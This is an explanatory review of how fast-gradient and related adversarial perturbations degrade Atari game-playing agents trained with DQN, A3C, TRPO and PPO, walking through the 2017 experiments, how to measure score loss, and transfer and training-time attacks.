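# How DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO Atari agents fail under fast-gradient attacks

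## How Atari agents choose actions and how a fast-gradient attack misleads them

An Atari agent is a neural network that receives images from a 1980s video game and chooses joystick actions. Researchers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent plays, the game awards points, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more points more likely. These agents play many games well, but they can start choosing bad actions and lose most of their score if someone shifts every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, using the agent's own network to compute the direction of each shift.

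*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes misleading changes to an input with little computation, and used it against image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied FGSM to Atari agents and found that it lowered scores in all four games tested, whichever of three algorithms had trained the agent. These agents were undefended, meaning they had not been trained to resist attacks. The algorithms covered here, DQN, A3C, TRPO and PPO, differ in what the network's outputs mean and in how the agent uses them to choose an action. Any explanation of why one agent fails sooner than another has to start from those differences.

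### From the screen to the joystick

The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard emulator for this research, produces colour frames of 210 × 160 pixels, 60 times a second. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues converted each frame to grey, shrank it, and cropped it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They gave the network the last four processed frames stacked together, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. The network therefore receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers for each decision. Huang and colleagues kept this format and rescaled the brightness values to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, adjacent grey levels in an 8-bit image, which has 256 levels, differ by 1/255, or about 0.004.

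In the setup that Huang and colleagues used, the agent picks an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action on the frames in between. The agent therefore makes about 15 decisions per second of play, and a single bad choice lasts for four frames.

The network is small by current standards. Two convolutional layers slide small filters across the stacked images (16 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, then 32 of 4 × 4), and a layer of 256 units combines the results. A final layer has one output for each available action. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists 4 actions for Breakout and 18 for Chopper Command, the same range that Mnih and colleagues gave for their set of games. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes training such a network as end-to-end, because nobody designs feature detectors for balls, paddles or enemies. The agent's only information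 about the current state of the game is the 28,224 numbers in the stacked images, so an attacker who can change them needs no access to the game.

### Four ways of training the agent

DQN (deep Q-network) produces a value-based agent, whose network outputs a Q-value for each action. The Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the future reward from taking action a in situation s and playing as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. It should equal the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation s′. The algorithm therefore computes the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is the discount factor, and adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between the target and Q(s, a). Mnih and colleagues stored the last million frames of play and trained on random batches from them, because consecutive frames are too alike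 to make good training data. During training, the agent sometimes acts at random to explore. At test time, it takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the same input always yields the same action.

A3C, or asynchronous advantage actor-critic, is a policy-gradient method, whose agents output a probability for each action directly. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) gave the network two sets of outputs. One passes through a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers summing to 1, to give the action probabilities. The other is a single estimate of future reward. In their main Atari comparison, sixteen copies of the agent played in parallel and updated shared weights every five actions without waiting for one another. Each update raises or lowers the probability of an action in proportion to its *advantage*,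 which is how much better the result was than the network had estimated. The objective also favours spread-out probabilities, to keep the agent from settling too early on one action. A2C is the synchronous form, in which the parallel copies update together. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found that it performed as well as A3C or better.

At test time, an A3C agent normally draws its action at random from the probabilities. If it sees the same image repeatedly, it chooses an action with probability 0.7 about seven times in ten. Because one image can lead to different actions, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) plots the most common action out of seven draws.

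TRPO (trust region policy optimization) deals with a weakness of plain policy-gradient training. The gradient gives a direction in which to change the weights but no safe distance, and one oversized step can ruin a good agent. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, therefore limited how far each update may move the action probabilities:

maximise E[ρ · A] subject to E[KL(old policy, new policy)] ≤ δ

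Here A is the advantage of the action taken, ρ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much two probability distributions differ. Huang and colleagues set the limit δ to 0.01. Like an A3C agent, a TRPO agent samples its action from the policy's probabilities. The original TRPO network for Atari had 33,500 weights, whereas the DQN network described above has roughly 680,000. Huang and colleagues used the DQN architecture for all three of their algorithms, so network size cannot explain the differences they found.

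PPO (proximal policy optimization) pursues the same aim with less machinery. In place of a hard limit, it maximises

E[min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) · A)]

where clip holds ρ within the stated range and c is a small number such as 0.2. Once an update has made a good action 20% more likely than before, making it more likely still earns nothing extra, and the algorithm can safely reuse each batch of play for several rounds of training. (The PPO paper writes c as ε, a letter that means something else entirely in the attack literature.) PPO agents, too, draw from their probabilities at test time.

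TRPO's trust region and PPO's clipping limit how much the action probabilities change when a training update changes the network's weights. An attacker changes the image while the weights stay fixed. Neither method directly limits how much the probabilities change in that case, so the trust region does not guarantee stability under attack. If TRPO or PPO agents do turn out to be sturdier, the cause must be some side effect of the training.

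### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM replaces the input x with

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is a loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from some reference answer. The gradient ∇ₓJ lists, for each of the 28,224 inputs, how fast J would rise if that input increased a little. Training uses the same calculus to change the network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. Every input with a nonzero gradient therefore moves up or down by exactly ε, however much it influences the output.

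For an image classifier the reference answer is the correct label. A game has no such label, and Huang and colleagues substituted the agent's own preference. They assumed that a well-trained agent's top-ranked action a* is the right one and took J to be the cross-entropy against a distribution that puts all its weight on a*, which reduces to

J = −log p(a* | x)

Raising J lowers the probability of the action the agent would otherwise favour. This works directly for A3C and TRPO agents. A DQN agent has no probabilities and always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change in the image usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and is useless to the attacker. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax when computing the attack. The agent itself still chose the action with the highest Q-value.

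At each decision, the attacker runs the network once on the true input to find a*, computes the gradient of J, adds the perturbation to the input, and passes the altered stack to the agent, which uses it to choose an action.

The gradient of this loss can be written out, and it reveals something about what FGSM does and doesn't aim at. If z(a) is the network's output for action a before the softmax (for DQN, the Q-value), then

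∇ₓJ = Σ p(a) · (∇ₓz(a) − ∇ₓz(a*))

with the sum running over all the other actions. The attack pushes up the rivals of a* relative to a*, each weighted by its current probability, so the likeliest rival counts most. Nothing in the formula refers to the game score. If the likeliest rival is nearly as good a move as a*, a successful perturbation may cost the agent little; if it sends the paddle away from the ball, the agent loses a point. FGSM is an attack on single decisions, and the damage to the score follows only indirectly, through the situations that the wrong actions lead to.

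The budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. Its size can only be judged against the pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to a photograph. On that network's input scale, 0.007 was the smallest difference between two pixel values in an 8-bit image. For Atari inputs running from 0 to 1, the smallest difference is about 0.004.

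The budget also needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the whole perturbation. Standard FGSM uses the ℓ∞ norm, under which no single input may change by more than ε. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the perturbation's Euclidean length (ℓ2) or the sum of its absolute changes (ℓ1), scaling each limit to match the size of a perturbation that changes every input by ε. With 28,224 inputs and ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 limit is about 28. That is enough to turn about 28 inputs from black to white and leave the rest untouched, which a person might well notice even though ε is the same.

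This is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and every weight. The attacker must also be able to alter the input after the game produces it and before the network receives it, but doesn't change the weights, the rules or the joystick. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, and Huang and colleagues point out that inputs altered this slightly become indistinguishable from the originals once converted to 8-bit images. An attack this small therefore works only on the decimal numbers fed to the network. Someone tampering with an 8-bit video signal would have to change a pixel by at least one whole grey level.

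Two variations recur in later experiments. The first, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small gradient steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and pulls the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat PGD as the multi-step form of FGSM in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The second is transfer, in which a perturbation computed on one network also works against another. Transfer lets an attacker who doesn't know an agent's weights train a substitute network and use it to compute the perturbation.

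### Why changes too small to see add up

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to explain how changing each pixel by one grey level, or even a quarter of one, can matter. If each input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every change raises the output. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the output rises by ε · m · n. For a given m, the effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε.

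For an Atari input, take ε = 0.004, about one grey level, and suppose that an output has an average absolute gradient of 0.01. (The second figure is an assumption for illustration.) Each input then contributes 0.004 × 0.01 = 0.00004, which is negligible. There are 28,224 of them, all pushing the same way, and the output moves by

0.004 × 0.01 × 28,224 ≈ 1.13

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, about half the contributions cancel the other half, and the typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The square root of 28,224 is 168, so the output typically moves by

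0.004 × 0.01 × 168 ≈ 0.007

The two images would look equally unaltered to a person, but one perturbation has 168 times the effect of the other. Real gradients vary in size, which narrows the gap a little. If they follow a bell curve with the same average size, the effect of the random perturbation rises to about 0.008, while that of the aligned perturbation stays at 1.13. Agents can therefore tolerate a lot of visual noise and still fail under FGSM, so a test with random noise is a poor guide to how an agent will perform under attack.

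The result also depends heavily on whether the attacker can alter the older frames in the stack. An attacker who can alter only the newest of the four frames controls 7,056 inputs, and the same calculation then gives 0.28.

Whether a shift of 1.13 changes the agent's behaviour depends on the action margin, which is the gap between its outputs for the preferred action and another action, and on how closely the network resembles a linear model over such a small distance. Huang and colleagues note that deep networks often learn functions made of surprisingly large linear pieces. Where the network is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, a single step can overshoot or head in a poor direction, and PGD's repeated corrections help.

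### Measuring the damage

An agent's return is its total score in one episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. The clean return is its return without an attack, and the attacked return is its return with one. Each is usually averaged over several episodes; Huang and colleagues used ten. The percentage of the clean return that an agent loses under attack can be a very misleading measure of the damage, because in many games an agent that presses buttons at random still scores points.

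Chopper Command is a good example. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives random play a score of 811 there. Suppose an attack takes an agent from 4,000 points to 1,000. It has lost 75% of its raw score, which sounds as if a quarter of its ability has survived. But 811 of the remaining 1,000 points require no ability at all. Normalised return corrects for this by putting random play at 0 and the agent's clean return at 1:

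normalised return = (attacked − random) / (clean − random)

In the example, this is (1,000 − 811) / (4,000 − 811) = 189 / 3,189, or about 0.06, so the agent keeps about 6% of its advantage over random play.

The distortion varies from game to game, so raw percentages are especially unreliable for comparing games. The TRPO paper by Schulman and colleagues reports scores for random play and for trained agents in three games that attack studies often use. The table combines those scores with a hypothetical attack that halves the trained agent's score in each game.

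| Game | Random play | Clean return | Half the clean return | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −20.4 | 20.9 | 10.45 | 0.75 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,908.6 | 954.3 | 0.47 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 568.4 | 284.2 | 0.27 |

After a "50% loss" in raw score, the Pong agent keeps three quarters of its advantage over random play, while the Space Invaders agent keeps about a quarter. Percentage losses are especially hard to interpret in Pong because the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's and runs from −21 to 21. An agent that fell from 20.9 to 0 would have lost 100% of its raw score but would still score as many points as its opponent, and one that fell to random play would have lost almost 200%.

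Rescaling of this kind is common, though the upper reference point differs. The human-normalised score, as DeepMind (2020) defines it, also sets random play at 0% but puts representative human performance at 100%. That suits measuring how good an agent is. For an attack, the agent's own clean return is the better reference because it shows how much of the agent's skill survives. However, the resulting score doesn't show how skilled the agent was to begin with, so a mediocre agent and an excellent one both score 0.5 if each loses half its advantage over random play. The score falls below 0 when an attack makes an agent play worse than chance, and it becomes erratic when the clean return is barely above random play, because the formula then divides by a small number.

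The measured random baseline depends on how test episodes start. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports a random-play score of 644 in Chopper Command when episodes start from positions taken from human play. With that baseline, the same fall from 4,000 to 1,000 leaves a normalised return of about 0.11, nearly double the earlier result.

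## The 2017 experiment on DQN, TRPO and A3C in four games

Unlike an image classifier, which learns from a fixed set of labelled pictures, an Atari agent gathers its own training data. The screens it sees depend on its actions, which depend on its training algorithm and its random initial weights. Huang and colleagues saw two ways this might make an attack less effective. Different algorithms might teach agents to rely on different features of the screen, some of which might be harder to disturb. Agents might also differ so much that a perturbation computed on one would not affect another, in which case keeping an agent's weights secret would protect it.

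Huang and colleagues tested both ideas in an experiment released in February 2017. A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir had described how an attacker could interfere with an agent while it was still learning. Huang and colleagues instead attacked agents that had finished training. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) credits them with first exposing this weakness.

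### Sixty agents, of which at most 36 faced the attack

Huang and colleagues chose Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders for variety, citing Chopper Command and Space Invaders as games with several enemies. In Chopper Command, the agent flies a helicopter that guards a convoy of trucks. In Pong, it moves a paddle up and down against a single opponent. In Seaquest, it steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and rescues divers. In Space Invaders, it controls a cannon that slides along the bottom of the screen under rows of descending aliens.

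The experiment used 60 agents, five for each combination of game and algorithm, each trained from different random initial weights. All of them used the small two-layer convolutional network from the 2013 DQN paper. TRPO ran for 2,000 iterations of 100,000 steps and A3C for 200 iterations of a million steps, so both trained for 200 million steps. Each TRPO or A3C run took a day and a half to two days. DQN trained for two days on a different type of machine, in epochs of 100,000 steps, but the paper doesn't give the total number of steps. The TRPO code came from rllab, a research toolkit, and the DQN and A3C code came from two outside projects.

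Of the 60 trained agents, Huang and colleagues attacked only those that performed "within 80% of the maximum score" over the last ten training iterations, with a limit of three for each pairing of game and algorithm. This probably means that an agent needed at least 80% of the best agent's score, so if the best one averaged 2,000 points, the cut-off was 1,600. They don't specify whether "the maximum" means the best of an algorithm's five agents or the best of all fifteen for the game. At most 36 agents were attacked, and probably fewer, because some pairings, such as A3C in Seaquest, had only one agent that met the standard. Each average return in the paper comes from ten episodes per agent.

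### One loss for all three algorithms

The softmax that lets the attack loss work on a DQN agent's Q-values has a setting called the temperature, T:

p(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(b)/T)

with the sum running over all actions b. Huang and colleagues set T to 1.

The conversion doesn't give the attacker an unfair advantage over DQN. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by the same researchers and a colleague, discusses the equivalent case of an image classifier that stops reporting its probabilities and outputs only its top label. The attacker then has less information to work with, but the classifier is no more robust, because every picture that fooled it before still does. A DQN agent hides its gradient in the same way by always taking the top action, and a white-box attacker can read the Q-values behind that choice anyway.

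The choice of temperature matters because it changes how much weight the attack gives to each rival action. A lower temperature also makes the loss steeper, but that alone doesn't help the attacker, since every version of the attack in this experiment ignores the overall size of the gradient. For a DQN agent with three actions and Q-values of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.95, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.341, 0.334 and 0.325, and the attack pushes up both rivals about equally. At T = 0.01 they are roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006, and nearly all the weight goes to the second-best action, which is the easiest to bring to the top. Using the same loss formula for every agent therefore doesn't guarantee that the attack is equally well aimed at each. Huang and colleagues report no results at other temperatures, and a different setting might have hurt the DQN agents more than the one they used.

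A second weakness, which affects all three algorithms, is that the loss ignores how harmful the replacement action is. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, argue that lowering the probability of the preferred action does not necessarily raise that of the worst action. They define the worst action as the one with the lowest Q-value and propose maximising its probability directly. They tested the idea on control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, so we can't infer from their results how much further an Atari score would fall.

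Huang and colleagues chose FGSM because it takes little computation, accepting that it would succeed somewhat less often than more computationally demanding attacks. Their reported returns under attack are therefore best read as upper bounds, since a better method could push the scores lower under the same limit on perturbation size. This strengthens the finding that the agents are vulnerable. Their ranking is less certain, because FGSM may fall further short of the best possible attack on one kind of agent than on another.

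### Three ways of spending the same ε

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 versions of the attack concentrate the change where it does most. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and d for the number of inputs, 28,224. The three perturbations η are:

- **ℓ∞:** η = ε · sign(g), so every input moves by ε.
- **ℓ2:** η = ε√d · g / ‖g‖₂, so each input moves in proportion to its gradient.
- **ℓ1:** the attacker takes the inputs in order of influence, largest |g| first, and pushes each to its minimum or maximum value until the changes add up to εd.

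With ε = 0.001, the ℓ2 version limits the perturbation to a Euclidean length of 0.168. An input whose gradient is ten times the root-mean-square value then changes by 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels, while most inputs hardly change. The ℓ1 version limits the total change across all inputs to 28.2.

The three budgets share one ε but are far from equal. Any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit is also within the ℓ2 limit, and any perturbation within the ℓ2 limit is also within the ℓ1 limit. The ℓ1 attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the other two, and many more.

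An invented gradient gives an idea of how much more. Suppose that 100 inputs around the ball have a gradient of 1 and the remaining 28,124 have a gradient of 0.01. For ε = 0.001, a linear model predicts that the loss will rise by

- 0.001 × (100 + 281) ≈ 0.38 under ℓ∞,
- 0.001 × 168 × √(100 + 2.8) ≈ 1.7 under ℓ2,
- 28.2 × 1 ≈ 28 under ℓ1, if the inputs around the ball have room to move that far.

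A real network stops behaving linearly long before the loss has risen by 28, so the last figure indicates only the direction. If every input had the same gradient, the three predictions would be identical. The more the agent's decision depends on a few pixels, the more the predictions differ, and in these games a few pixels often determine the decision.

Huang and colleagues found that the ℓ1 attack caused the largest drops at a given ε. Much of this follows from how they scaled the budgets, but the result wasn't guaranteed, because a linear approximation computed at the original image could easily have failed for changes as large as black to white. In their Pong example, the ball is travelling towards a DQN agent's paddle, and the perturbation adds a fake ball below the real one. The agent misses the real ball and loses the point. A person would easily see the fake ball and might well be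 fooled by it too.

In the ℓ∞ example from the same game, the agent also misses the ball and loses the point, even though the perturbation is so small that converting the image to 8 bits would remove it.

All three formulas treat the whole stack of four frames as the input, which gives the attacker more power than someone tampering with a video feed would have. Each frame appears in four successive stacks. The attacker computes a new perturbation for each stack, so the agent can receive four different versions of the same frame, each tailored to the current decision. Someone tampering with the video feed could change each frame only once, and the same altered frame would remain in the input for the next three decisions.

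### How far the scores fell

The attack worked on every algorithm in every game. Huang and colleagues plot average return against ε for all twelve pairings but give no table of scores. They quantify the damage only once in the text, reporting that an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 lowered performance by 50% or more in many cases. They don't list those cases. A 50% loss also isn't equally severe in every game, because random play already earns part of the raw score in some of them.

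Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that agents trained with TRPO and A3C "seem to be more resistant" than those trained with DQN. In the results section, they add that DQN agents are more susceptible especially to ℓ∞ attacks, and especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They do not rank A3C against TRPO.

In Pong, the DQN agents did worse than the TRPO and A3C agents under the ℓ∞ attack. Wrong decisions are also easiest to follow in this game. For example, OpenAI describes an agent that moves its paddle down when it should move it up.

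**Seaquest** has the same ordering, but the A3C result comes from the only agent that met the selection rule. According to OpenAI, the attack interfered with the agent's ability to spot enemies. That could lower the score, because the submarine would miss targets and also fail to avoid them.

**Space Invaders** follows the pattern as well, with DQN again the most susceptible to the ℓ∞ attack.

All three kinds of agent also lost points in Chopper Command, but it is the only one of the four games that Huang and colleagues don't list as one where DQN did notably worse than the other agents. The omission means only that they saw no gap worth noting, not that DQN did better. The number of enemies can't alone explain the difference, because Space Invaders also has several enemies and is on the list.

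The ranking also depends on the norm. The claim that DQN is weaker applies most strongly to ℓ∞ attacks, which spread tiny changes over the whole screen. ℓ1 attacks, which can add fake balls to the screen, give less reason to prefer an A3C or TRPO agent.

Any such ranking also depends on ε. Each agent gets its clean return when there is no perturbation, and a large enough perturbation pushes every agent close to its lowest possible score, so one kind of agent can look sturdier than another only at values in between. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked Pong agents that used the same network. Their ℓ2 budget was 1.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.009 if their inputs also ran from 0 to 1. The DQN, A3C and TRPO agents all finished between −20.3 and −20.5, close to the worst possible score. So the 2017 finding is best understood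 as a claim about how soon agents fail as the perturbation grows.

### Attacks computed on a different agent

The white-box attacks show that these agents are vulnerable, but the attacker needs the agent's weights to carry them out. Huang and colleagues therefore ran two tests in which the attacker had to compute the perturbation on a substitute network.

In the first, *transfer across policies*, the attacker knows the game, the training algorithm, its settings and the network's architecture, but not the target's initial random weights. The substitute was another top-performing agent trained with the same algorithm on the same game. In the second, *transfer across algorithms*, the attacker also doesn't know the algorithm or its settings, and the substitute was trained with one of the other two algorithms.

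The experiment covered every available pair of a target agent and a substitute, the agent on which the attack was computed. With three agents per algorithm, there are six such pairs within each algorithm. When the substitute comes from another algorithm, each of the three targets faces six possible substitutes, which makes 18 pairs. A3C had only one agent in Seaquest, so attacks from one A3C agent to another could not be tested in that game.

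As expected, the white-box attack did the most damage, followed by attacks using a substitute trained with the same algorithm, then those using a substitute trained with a different algorithm. The paper shows the sizes of these gaps only in plots. In most of the games, even the weakest attack lowered returns significantly, particularly at larger values of ε. This goes against the idea that agents develop unrelated weaknesses because their training experiences differ so much. Secrecy also offers limited protection, since training a substitute took two days or less on a single rented machine.

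In most pairings of game and algorithm, an ℓ1 perturbation computed on an agent trained with a different algorithm was nearly as effective as one computed on the target itself. The fake ball may explain why, though Huang and colleagues didn't test this. The ℓ∞ attack spreads a faint pattern over 28,224 inputs to exploit one network's particular weights, and another network may respond differently. The ℓ1 attack can put a bright spot in the wrong place that resembles an object in the game, and any agent that has learned to follow the ball has some reason to react to it. If this is right, the ℓ1 attack transfers well because it changes what the picture shows, and we can learn less from it about hidden quirks of neural networks than from the ℓ∞ attack.

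The transfer tests were also easier for the attacker than a true black-box attack would be. In the second test, the attacker was assumed to know nothing about the training settings, but all the agents shared one architecture and input format, so the substitute differed from the target only in how it had learned its weights. Later work by He and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on substitutes with different architectures, and the results varied a lot by game. In Pong, the transferred attack lowered their DQN agent's score only from 19.83 to 18.38, while a white-box attack lowered it to −20.31. In Chopper Command, the transferred attack lowered the DQN score from 3,556 to 2,015, compared with 401 for the white-box attack. Transfer between agents that share an architecture therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an attack will transfer when the attacker has to guess the architecture.

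### How much weight the ranking can bear

The attacks caused large drops in performance in all twelve pairings of algorithm and game, so the finding that all three algorithms produce vulnerable agents needs little statistical support. The evidence that DQN is more fragile than A3C and TRPO is much weaker, because it comes from comparing small groups.

No group contained more than three agents. If DQN and A3C agents were equally robust and differed only because of their random initial weights, three DQN agents would all rank below three A3C agents one time in twenty. In Seaquest, where one A3C agent was compared with at most three DQN agents, it would rank above all of them at least one time in four. Running ten episodes per agent averages out the luck of individual games but not the effect of an agent's initial weights. The agreement among three games makes chance a less likely explanation,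 but it would be more persuasive if the paper reported how much agents trained with the same algorithm differed from each other under attack.

Selecting agents by clean return also makes the results harder to interpret. The selection is reasonable because the attack assumes that the agent's preferred action is the right one, and pushing a bad agent away from that action might even improve its play. But it means that the experiment compared the best runs of each algorithm, which may not resemble the ordinary ones. If higher-scoring agents tend to be more fragile, the results overstate the fragility of an algorithm's typical run, and if they tend to be sturdier, the results understate it.

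The bias would also differ between algorithms. Huang and colleagues kept one of the five A3C agents in Seaquest, but three of five for any pairing of algorithm and game in which all five did well, so the A3C Seaquest sample is much more extreme. Attacking the rejected agents as well would have shown the direction of the bias. Huang and colleagues report no such test, though it would have taken little extra work because they had already trained the agents.

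The selection of agents also didn't ensure that the algorithms had similar scores before the attack. If the 80% rule applied within each algorithm, a DQN agent only had to come close to the best DQN agent's score, whatever A3C had scored in the same game. An agent that starts with a higher score can lose more points, and the paper plots raw returns rather than normalised ones.

The DQN, TRPO and A3C agents used the same network architecture, but they differed in whose code trained them, what the network's outputs meant and how the agent chose an action from those outputs. They possibly also differed in how much play they had experienced, because training was matched by number of steps for TRPO and A3C but by time for DQN. The experiment can't separate these factors, and Huang and colleagues don't attribute the gap to any one of them. A DQN agent trained for longer, or with different code,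 might have ranked differently.

Huang and colleagues also do not report returns under random noise of the same size as their perturbations, a control that would have been easy to run. Without it, it is hard to tell whether DQN agents are especially vulnerable to adversarial perturbations or less tolerant of any change to the image. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, which appeared three months later, compared FGSM with random noise, but only for A3C agents.

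## Two early studies of Pong: DQN and A3C tested separately

Two other papers from the first half of 2017 tested attacks on agents playing Pong. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) used DQN and focused mainly on corrupting an agent while it was still learning. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song attacked a fully trained A3C agent and included the random-noise comparison that the four-game study lacked.

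### Changing a DQN agent's decisions one at a time

Behzadan and Munir copied the design of the Atari DQN agent but trained it on a version of Pong written in Python rather than the emulated Atari game. The opponent followed simple rules, and the game sent the agent eight screens per second. Each input was a stack of four grey frames of 80 × 80 pixels, and the agent could move its paddle up, move it down or leave it still. After about 1.5 million training iterations, which took 16 hours, the agent won 51% of the time. After two weeks, it won more than 80% of the time.

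They tried FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which changes a few pixels by a large amount. JSMA computes how strongly each pixel affects each of the network's outputs, changes the pixels with the most influence towards the attacker's chosen action, and repeats this until the network selects that action.

At regular intervals during training, Behzadan and Munir copied the network, drew 100 observations from the agent's stored play, and tried to make the network choose a different action. JSMA succeeded on all 100 throughout training. FGSM's success rate, with a fixed budget, fell by about one percent for every 100,000 further observations. They don't explain the decline. Perhaps the gaps between the Q-values grew as the agent learned, so the same perturbation changed fewer decisions. The results don't show which attack is stronger for a given size of perturbation, because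 Behzadan and Munir don't give a number for the FGSM budget or report how much JSMA altered the images.

These success rates measure how often the attack changed the agent's decision. Behzadan and Munir did not have a fully trained agent play whole games under attack, so they report no return under those conditions. The return can't be inferred from the success rates, because a wrong move doesn't always lose a point.

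To test transfer, they trained a second network with a similar architecture and applied the same perturbations to it. More than 70% of the perturbations also worked on the second network, for both FGSM and JSMA. This test was easier than the one in the four-game study, where each substitute agent had learned from its own games. Here the second network learned from the first one's stored play, so the two differed only in their random initial weights and the randomness of training.

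### Attacking an agent while it learns

The paper's main experiment was a *policy induction attack*, which aims to make an agent learn a policy the attacker has chosen. The attacker knows the agent's input format, its reward function and roughly how often the agent updates the frozen copy of its network that it uses to compute training targets. The attacker doesn't know the agent's weights or architecture.

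Before the agent starts learning, the attacker trains a separate DQN to lose at Pong by using the negative of the game score as its reward. The attacker also sets up a replica of the agent's network and trains it on the agent's observations. At each step, the losing DQN selects an action for the next screen. The attacker then uses JSMA to alter that screen until the replica selects the same action, and sends the altered screen to the agent.

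This harms the agent in two ways. If the perturbation transfers from the replica, the agent makes a bad move immediately. The altered screen also goes into the agent's memory, and the agent later trains on it. DQN's training target depends on the Q-values for the next screen, so if that screen is altered, the agent learns from a wrong estimate of future reward. An attack on an agent that has finished training can only cause bad moves, which stop when the attack stops.

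The attacked agent's reward soon fell below that of an agent left to train normally, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. Behzadan and Munir plot the rewards but don't give final scores. They measured reward while the attack was still running, so the plot doesn't show how much of the drop came from bad moves made in the moment and how much from lasting damage to the weights.

A follow-up later that year, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), separated the two. Behzadan and Munir trained DQN agents on the real Atari versions of Pong and Breakout. When an agent was close to its best performance, they began altering each observation with a fixed probability, using FGSM at ε = 0.004. Returns fell and then recovered at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, but did not recover within the experiment at 0.8 and 1.0. When the agents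 were then tested on clean images, those that had recovered played almost as well as before the attack. Those attacked at 0.8 or 1.0 played much worse, so heavy attack had done lasting damage to what they had learned.

They suggest that the agent can adapt only once its memory holds enough altered screens for the random training batches to represent them.

### Is it the direction or just the disturbance?

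Kos and Song trained an A3C agent on Atari Pong until it achieved the best possible reward over a number of episodes. They shrank each frame to 42 × 42 pixels, or 1,764 inputs, a sixteenth as many as in the usual stack of four 84 × 84 frames. They then altered every frame with either random noise or FGSM at ε = 0.001 or 0.005. Their FGSM attack used the same loss as the four-game study.

For the noise, Kos and Song drew a number between 0 and β for each pixel. The agent performed well at β = 0.02 or less, but its performance collapsed at 0.05 and above. FGSM succeeded with much smaller perturbations. They describe it as an order of magnitude more effective in one place and "orders of magnitude" more effective in another. They show the returns only in plots.

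The noise was larger than the attack. At β = 0.02, noise changes a pixel by 0.01 on average, ten times the change FGSM makes at ε = 0.001 and twice the change at ε = 0.005. The noise still did little harm while FGSM did a lot, so the damage from FGSM must come mainly from the direction of its changes. The linear model predicts a gap of this kind, about 42-fold for 1,764 inputs when the changes are equal in size.

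The collapse at β = 0.05 is harder to interpret because noise drawn between 0 and β never darkens a pixel. On average, it brightens the whole picture by β/2, or 0.025. The effects of a uniform shift needn't cancel out as those of random signs do, so the agent may have failed because of the added brightness rather than the random variation between pixels. A cleaner control changes every input by exactly ε and picks each sign at random, as *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) did for a DQN controlling a delivery vehicle's energy use.

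Two years later, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) still seemed to consider the question open in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They found that small uniform noise alone significantly harmed Atari agents, and blamed the narrow range of images seen in training. Atari screens lack the grain, obstructions and lighting changes found in photographs, so agents never have to learn to ignore them.

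*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) compares noise with an attack at equal ε on DQN and A2C, the synchronous form of A3C. The attack takes a single gradient step, using the loss from the four-game study and an ℓ2 limit on the perturbation. The table gives the agents' average returns over five episodes.

| Game | Agent | ε | Clean | Random noise | Gradient attack |
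|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 0.004 | 20.5 | 19.9 | −20.6 |
| Pong | A2C | 0.008 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −21.0 |
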